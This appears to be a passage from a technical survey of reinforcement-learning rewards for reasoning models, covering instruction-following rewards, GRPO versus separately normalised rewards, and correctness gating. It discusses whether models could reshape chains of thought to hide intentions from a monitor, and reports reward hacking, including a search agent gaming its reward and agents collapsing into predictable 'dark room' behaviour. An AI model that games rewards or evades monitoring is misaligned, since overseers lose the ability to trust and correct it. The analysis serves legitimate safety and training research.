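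Zhang and colleagues obtained larger gains on IFBench, even with the simpler reward, so compliance training need not be narrow. They used broader training data, with 16,000 prompts from several sources, including a training set by IFBench's creators. The highest IFBench score was still only 40.5%, about the same as the 39.5% they measured for OpenAI's older GPT-4.1. Their largest gain, from 35.8 to 84.9 for the Llama model on MulDimIF, is weaker evidence of generalisation because the training data included material from MulDimIF.

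### When obeying the constraint spoils the answer

In Zhang and colleagues' formula, the reward depends only on the listed constraints, so a response can satisfy them all and still be useless because it doesn't do what the user asked. In the worked example, output D would earn full marks for a short French sentence that gives the wrong total. A judge can assess relevance or quality, but only if the constraints include it.

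This pressure appeared in RAIF's training, where responses that met more constraints won out even if they were less coherent, fluent or clear. RAIF added imitation partly to counteract it. Ren and colleagues' results may show the same problem. Their strongest model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, improved from 79.7 to 87.1 on IFEval but fell from 7.6 to 7.1 on WritingBench, while their other models gained 10 points or more on IFEval and improved slightly on WritingBench. Compliance benchmarks are poor at detecting such losses because they measure much the same thing as the reward.

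For mathematics, a developer could reward compliance only when the answer is correct, but that would require prompts with both a known answer and constraints, as in MathIF. RAIF and Ren and colleagues instead mixed ordinary mathematics problems with separate instruction-following prompts. A model trained this way never has to sacrifice accuracy on a problem to follow an instruction, so stable benchmark scores do not show that compliance leaves accuracy intact when the two conflict.

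### Should the chain of thought obey too?

Most compliance rewards apply to the answer the user sees. In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models also follow instructions about their chain of thought. They paired each of 300 mathematics, science and common-sense questions with one of six instructions, such as reasoning in Hindi, staying within a word limit, using only capital letters or writing in JSON. They applied the same instruction either to the chain of thought or to reasoning written in the visible response.

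Six open-weight models followed instructions 15.6% of the time in their chain of thought and 57.3% of the time in their visible reasoning. The best model reached about 25% in its chain of thought, compared with 78.7% in its response. No model ever followed an instruction to write its chain of thought in JSON or all capitals. Compliance was lower on harder sets of questions, even after adjusting for reasoning length.

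In one exception, DeepSeek-R1 kept its chain of thought in the requested language every time. Its language reward may have helped, although most of the languages tested were neither English nor Chinese. Aggarwal and Welleck's length-controlled models also learned to follow instructions about the chain of thought when rewarded for doing so. Low compliance may therefore be due more to a lack of training on such instructions than to a fixed limit of reasoning models.

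Kwon and colleagues consider low compliance a defect. A user who cannot read English may want to follow the reasoning in Hindi, and a user who pays by the token may want shorter reasoning. They also argue that a program can audit reasoning more easily when it has a fixed structure, and that obedient reasoning leaves less room for reward hacking and malicious prompts. The practical benefits are clear, but their experiments do not test the claims about safety. Writing output B's false premise of 101 numbers in perfect JSON might help a program find the premise, but would not correct it.

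Kwon and colleagues also tried to fix this with supervised fine-tuning, training OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on chains of thought rewritten to comply. With 238 examples, compliance rose from 11% to 27% and accuracy fell from 77% to 73%, though with 300 questions that drop could be chance. Training on 715 more examples raised compliance to 44% but lowered accuracy to 68%, a drop less likely to be chance. They attribute the loss to overfitting, since the training questions differed from the test questions.

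OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* draws the opposite conclusion from similar findings, because a model that can reshape its chain of thought on request might also be able to hide its intentions from a monitor. OpenAI tested 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks, with instructions such as avoiding certain keywords, using only lowercase letters or adding a given word to every sentence. Compliance ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it.

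Larger models had somewhat more control over their chain of thought, but control fell when models reasoned for longer. It also fell during reinforcement learning, by more than a factor of ten in one 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised compliance slightly. OpenAI acknowledges that it does not know why control is so low or whether it will stay low. It also acknowledges that obeying a user's instruction is only a proxy for deliberately evading a monitor. Low control does not guarantee an informative chain of thought either. Yan and Hewitt's experiments showed that the text can mislead even when no one has asked the model to change it.

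The disagreement is about whether training a model to obey harmless instructions about its reasoning would also make it better at concealment. OpenAI has some indirect evidence that it might not. When it used an automatic search to find prompts that increased control, the gains carried over poorly to new types of instruction. But prompts do not change a model's weights, and training might have a broader effect. Kwon and colleagues' fine-tuning does not rule this out, because it used the same six types of instruction as their test.

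The kind of instruction probably matters too. If a model reasons in Hindi, any monitor that can read Hindi can still follow the content, but avoiding the words most relevant to a problem is close to the skill a model would need to hide its reasoning. A tight length limit is somewhere in between, because it can force a model to leave out steps.

Rewarding obedience in the chain of thought would also require a checker to read it, and would conflict with OpenAI's commitment not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the reasoning of its frontier models. For language and format, a simpler option is to have a second model translate the finished reasoning or convert it to JSON for the user, while the monitor reads the original. This would not help a user who wants to pay for fewer tokens, since the model has already written the full reasoning.

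## How should correctness, step and compliance rewards be combined?

When a prompt has several rewards, developers usually add them up and give the total to GRPO, which normalises it within each group of solutions. This normalisation can change how much each reward counts, so training often applies different weights from the ones the designer chose.

### What GRPO does to a sum of rewards

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and obeying the user's constraints earns 0.1. In a group of four solutions, two are correct, and one correct and one incorrect solution obey the constraints. The rewards are 1.1, 1.0, 0.1 and 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.50, so the advantages are about +1.09, +0.90, −0.90 and −1.09. Obeying raises a solution's advantage by about 0.2 and a correct answer raises it by about 2, which keeps the 1:10 ratio the designer chose.

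Now suppose that all four answers are correct and two of the solutions obey. The rewards are 1.1, 1.1, 1 and 1, the standard deviation is 0.05, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Obeying is now worth 2, as much as a correct answer was worth before. If a share f of the solutions in such a group earns the bonus, the gap between those that earn it and those that don't is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{f(1-f)}}$$

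which is at least 2 and does not depend on the size of the bonus.

In the earlier calculation, a bonus of 0.01 for passing the step checker barely changed the optimal policy at a KL coefficient of 0.05. That calculation used the raw reward, but GRPO normalizes rewards within each group. When every answer in a group is correct, normalization multiplies the bonus by at least 200 and leaves the KL penalty unchanged. Even a tiny tie-breaking term can therefore determine what the policy learns from prompts it has already solved.

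Such groups become common as training succeeds. With 16 solutions per prompt, about 44% of groups are entirely correct when the policy's accuracy is 95%, and about 85% are when it is 99%. Similarly, on a problem that the policy solves 5% of the time, about 44% of groups contain only wrong answers, and obedience alone determines the update in those groups.

The checker's mistakes also get full weight. If four solutions are all correct and follow the instructions but the checker wrongly rejects one, that solution gets an advantage of −1.73, the same as if it were the only wrong answer. A checker that tends to reject one style of valid reasoning will push the policy away from that style. Gating the bonus on correctness, as Fan and colleagues did with their process score, does not help, because every solution in the group passes the gate.

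### Normalising each reward separately

Normalising the total reward also discards information. Suppose two solutions can each earn one point for correctness and one for obedience. If one earns nothing and the other earns one point, their advantages are −1 and +1. If the other earns both points, the advantages are the same, even though it is now better on both correctness and obedience.

To preserve this difference, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, propose normalising each reward within the group before adding them up. For rewards $r_1, \dots, r_n$ with weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the advantage of solution i is

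$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i} - \mathrm{mean}(r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_k)}$$

A last step rescales these totals across the whole batch of prompts, so advantages do not grow with the number of rewards. Before rescaling, the better solution in the example now gets +1 if it wins on one reward and +2 if it wins on both.

The weights keep their effect because they are applied after normalisation. In the group where all four answers are correct and two solutions obey, a weight of 0.1 gives compliance advantages of ±0.1 instead of ±1. If the designer instead builds the weight into the reward, by giving 0.1 for obedience, dividing by the standard deviation cancels it in every group.

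Liu and colleagues overstate one benefit of GDPO. In their example, three solutions earn 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. Each solution has a total of 1, so GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. Liu and colleagues claim that GDPO would give non-zero advantages, but with equal weights its advantages are also zero, because the two sets of normalised scores are exact opposites and cancel.

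Separate normalisation can also make a rare failure count for too much. Suppose 8 of 16 solutions are correct, and only one of the 16, a correct one, disobeys the instructions. With equal weights, its advantage is +1 for correctness and −3.87 for compliance, or −2.87 in total. An obedient wrong answer gets −0.74. If GRPO normalised the sum instead, both would get −0.88.

### Tests on tool calling and mathematics

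Liu and colleagues first compared the methods on tool calling, in which a model must call outside programs with the right names and parameters. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| | GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
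| | GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| | GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | None | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| | GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| | GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GDPO did slightly better on both measures. Some of the improvement may come from reweighting the rewards rather than from preserving information, since the correctness reward had six times the range of the format reward and GDPO gave the two equal weight.

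Liu and colleagues attribute the 0% to unstable training, but the model may have needed the amplification described above. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the format reward full weight in groups where the tool calls are equally good. Without that division, the much larger correctness reward may have outweighed the format reward.

In the mathematics experiments, a correct answer earned a reward of 1, and a response of at most 4,000 tokens earned another 1. Three models were trained on about 40,000 competition problems. The length reward was easier to earn, and in the smallest model it reached its maximum within about 100 steps while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered more with GDPO than with GRPO, and with GRPO it began to decline again after about 400 steps.

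Training with either method lowered all three models' accuracy on AIME, but GDPO lowered it less. Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 63.7% to 54.6% with GRPO and to 56.9% with GDPO. Across three models and five benchmarks, GDPO produced fewer over-long responses than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and equally accurate in one. The claim that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO therefore holds for length but not for accuracy.

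### Gating an easy reward on a hard one

Lowering the weight of the length reward did not reliably protect accuracy. When Liu and colleagues cut it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the share of over-long AIME responses changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly weakened the model's adherence to the length limit.

They then paid the length reward only for correct answers. The averages below cover the same model on five mathematics benchmarks.

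| Training | Accuracy, all five | Over-long, all five | Accuracy, AIME | Over-long, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 54.2% | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, ungated | 68.3% | 0.9% | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, ungated | 68.9% | 0.2% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, gated | 68.3% | 10.7% | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, gated | 70.3% | 4.9% | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With GDPO, the gate improved accuracy but also led to more over-long responses. With GRPO, it raised accuracy on AIME but not on average. Over-long responses increased most on AIME, as would be expected from the theory of gated rewards for problems that the model often fails to solve.

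The gate also raises the weight of correctness, which could explain part of its benefit. In a group where every correct solution is short, the gated length reward equals the correctness reward, so correctness counts twice. Once the gate was in place, lowering the length weight did have a steady effect on the number of over-long responses.

A coding experiment suggests that extra rewards reduce correctness under GDPO. With rewards for passing tests and for length, GDPO had a higher average pass rate than GRPO on four benchmarks (63.4% against 60.9%). Adding a reward for code that runs without errors lowered GDPO's average to 62.0% and raised GRPO's to 61.9%. GDPO still produced fewer errors and fewer over-long responses than GRPO.

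### A search agent that did better with one gated total

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book that informally records small-scale training runs, describes a case where separate normalisation did worse. In one series of runs, a 4-billion-parameter model learned to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. It earned a correctness reward for overlap between its answer and the right one (the F1 score), plus a reward for basing the answer on the retrieved text. It was penalised for excessive searches, repeated searches and malformed tool calls.

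At first Verma simply added the five terms. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50, but exact-match accuracy had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. The run collapsed around step 1,302. It collapsed again around step 1,416 after Verma doubled the length limit in case truncation was the cause.

The replacement let the other four terms count only to the extent that the answer was right:

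$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,(\text{grounding} - \text{penalties})$$

where σ is the logistic function. The multiplier is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for an F1 score of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. One side effect is that a completely wrong answer escapes the penalties, so the agent loses nothing by repeating searches on a question it is going to get wrong.

A smooth gate is useful because it gives a nearly correct answer some credit for good searching. Verma argues that the gate should be smooth so that the reward remains differentiable, but this reason does not apply to GRPO, which never differentiates the reward.

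According to Verma, the gate stopped the reward hacking. It probably wasn't the only cause, because a later run without the gate got worse but did not collapse. The most successful version of the agent also used Clip-Cov, which limits updates on the tokens most responsible for making the policy's outputs less varied.

Four further runs normalised the five terms separately, and none did better than the gated total. (Verma calls this method GDPO too, but distinguishes it from the one developed at Nvidia.) Verma gives two explanations:

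- **Dilution.** After normalisation, correctness counts for no more than avoiding repeated searches. If five equally weighted terms are uncorrelated, each supplies a fifth of the variance in the total advantage.
- **Conflict.** Searching more often makes an answer more likely to be right but also raises its cost. Once both terms have the same scale, they partly cancel.

Neither problem is unique to separate normalisation. A weight of 2 on correctness would raise its share of the variance from a fifth to a half, and any sum that penalises searches has the same conflict, though a small penalty makes it milder. These runs are also weak evidence against the method, because one was unstable or crashed, another ran out of memory, and the comparison with the earlier agent may reflect Clip-Cov as well as the gate. They do illustrate the danger of weighting minor penalties as heavily as correctness.

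### When dividing by the standard deviation causes collapse

A small added reward can do more harm than just diluting the correctness reward. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained Qwen3 models to play ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks. Success earned 10 points and failure earned none. Before each move, the model also predicted what it would observe next, and it earned 0.1 times the improvement in its prediction score. These prediction rewards total at most 0.1 over a whole game, one hundredth of the reward for success.

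In a group where every attempt fails, however, the small rewards supply most of the variation. Let $s_i$ be the total improvement in attempt i and λ the coefficient of 0.1. If other differences are negligible, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{\lambda s_i - \lambda \bar s}{\lambda \sigma_s} = \frac{s_i - \bar s}{\sigma_s}$$

where $\bar s$ and $\sigma_s$ are the mean and standard deviation within the group. The coefficient cancels, so making it smaller does not help. Wang confirmed this with coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. All three runs ended with success rates of 1% or less.

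The models had learned to stay where they could predict everything, and their prediction accuracy reached 100% while their success rate fell to zero. Groups in which every attempt failed became more common, which strengthened the incentive to stay predictable. The effect was stronger than it would be in most mathematics training, because this implementation normalised over every step of every attempt in a group. With up to 200 values pooled, an advantage can be as large as 14, whereas with four values it can be at most 1.5.

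The table shows how several remedies affected the 4-billion-parameter model. Each success rate is the average of the last six evaluations during training, with a standard error of about 3.4 points.

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GRPO, no prediction reward | 49.5% |
| GRPO with the prediction reward | 1.0% |
| Prediction reward, ignoring groups in which every attempt fails | 39.6% |
| Prediction reward, normalised separately | 31.2% |
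| Prediction reward, no division by the standard deviation | 51.6% |
| No prediction reward, no division by the standard deviation | 52.6% |

Removing the division prevented the collapse, which is good evidence that the division was a necessary part of the cause. The last two rows show that the prediction reward did not help even without the division. GDPO-style separate normalisation also prevented the collapse but left the model well below the baseline. It caps the small reward's influence but keeps that influence constant even when the differences between attempts become trivial.

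The collapse required both amplification and a small reward that the model could exploit. When Wang replaced the prediction reward with random noise of the same variance, success fell to 23.4%, but the model did not get stuck at zero.

Wang tested game and shopping agents, not mathematics or instruction following, and ran many of the variants only once. Still, the algebra applies to any reward that varies among failures. If a compliance bonus is added to the correctness reward and a problem is too hard for the policy, GRPO trains the policy at full strength to write wrong answers that follow the instructions. Gating the bonus on correctness removes this pressure, because all wrong answers then earn zero.

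Whether the division helps depends on which reward it amplifies, so these results need not contradict the tool-calling experiment, where removing it left the model unable to learn the format. The division amplifies any small reward that varies when the main one does not. That is useful if the small reward has a reliable checker and the behaviour is worth learning, as with the tool-calling format, and harmful if the model can exploit the reward.

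### How sensitive is training to small changes?

If small rewards can gain full weight, slight changes to a reward might produce very different models. Xu tested this by training three models from a version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, which accepts images and text. The prompts fell into three classes (safety, human values and general requests), each with its own reward model.

Model-1 and Model-2 were trained on the same data and differed only in what Xu calls a slight modification to the safety reward model. Model-3 used the same reward models as Model-1, but its training set left out about 200 prompts that annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal. Both changes led to large differences on safety and human-value benchmarks outside the training distribution. Xu considers this strong evidence that small changes in a reward can cause large shifts in the policy.

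Xu's evidence is limited because the paper does not quantify the change to the safety reward, so we can't tell whether it was small in the sense the theory requires. The 200 omitted prompts also lay on the boundary between safe and unsafe requests, where rewards for harmlessness and helpfulness are most likely to conflict, so omitting them could have a larger effect than omitting 200 random prompts.

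Xu also reports no repeated runs, despite acknowledging that results commonly vary from run to run. Retraining Model-1 with a different random seed would have shown how large a difference can arise by chance.

Even if the differences are real, Xu's normalisation of rewards within groups of eight could explain them without a tie between optimal policies. Suppose a reward model gives a smaller group of four acceptable responses scores of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93. Their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. If a revised model scored the first response 0.94 and left the other scores unchanged, that response's advantage would change from −1.34 to +1.34.

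Verma provides a way to judge how many runs such comparisons need. If σ is the standard deviation between repeated runs, detecting a true difference of Δ with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level takes about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \cdot 2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs of each method. Verma's own runs had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, which means 16 runs per method to detect a difference of 5 points and nearly 100 to detect 2. With five runs each, GDPO's 2.6-point gain in tool-calling accuracy would be reliably detectable only if σ were about 1.5 points or less.

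### What each method guards against

None of these studies combined correctness, step and compliance rewards. The table shows the advantage each method would give the four outputs from the worked example if all three rewards had equal weight. A is sound and follows the user's instructions, B reaches the right total from two false premises, C is sound but disobeys the user, and D follows the instructions but gets the answer wrong. In the gated version, wrong answers receive neither step nor compliance rewards, and GRPO normalises the total reward.

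| Output | Plain sum, GRPO | Normalised separately | Gated sum, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.52 | +2.06 | +1.04 |
| B | +0.17 | −0.35 | +0.45 |
| C | −0.51 | −0.25 | +0.15 |
| D | −1.18 | −1.46 | −1.64 |

The gate separates right answers from wrong ones the most, but in this group it reinforces both the spurious solution and the disobedient one. It stops reinforcing them once the policy solves the prompt reliably. If a second copy of A replaced D, the gated sum would give each A an advantage of +0.96, B −0.58 and C −1.35. Under GRPO, a gated sum therefore trains the policy to answer correctly first, and later uses the step and compliance rewards to favor some correct answers over others. At that later stage, any errors in the step and compliance checkers also get full weight.

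Separate normalisation discourages B and C from the start, but it depends more on those checkers while the policy is still learning to solve the problem. Developers can also combine it with a gate, as in the most accurate mathematics run above.

| Method | Guards against | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum under GRPO | Neglect of a small reward when answers are all right or all wrong | Amplifies errors and exploits in that reward |
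| Sum without dividing by the standard deviation | Amplification of small rewards | The policy may never learn the behaviour that a small reward pays for |
| Separate normalisation, with weights applied afterwards | Loss of distinctions between rewards, and small rewards exceeding their set weight in solved groups | Rare failures count heavily, and extra rewards dilute correctness |
| Gate on correctness | Reward for obedient or well-argued wrong answers | Teaches no obedience on problems the policy cannot solve, and has no effect once every answer is right |
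| Ignoring groups in which every answer is wrong | Small rewards taking over on problems that are too hard | Discards data, and leaves groups of correct answers unchanged |
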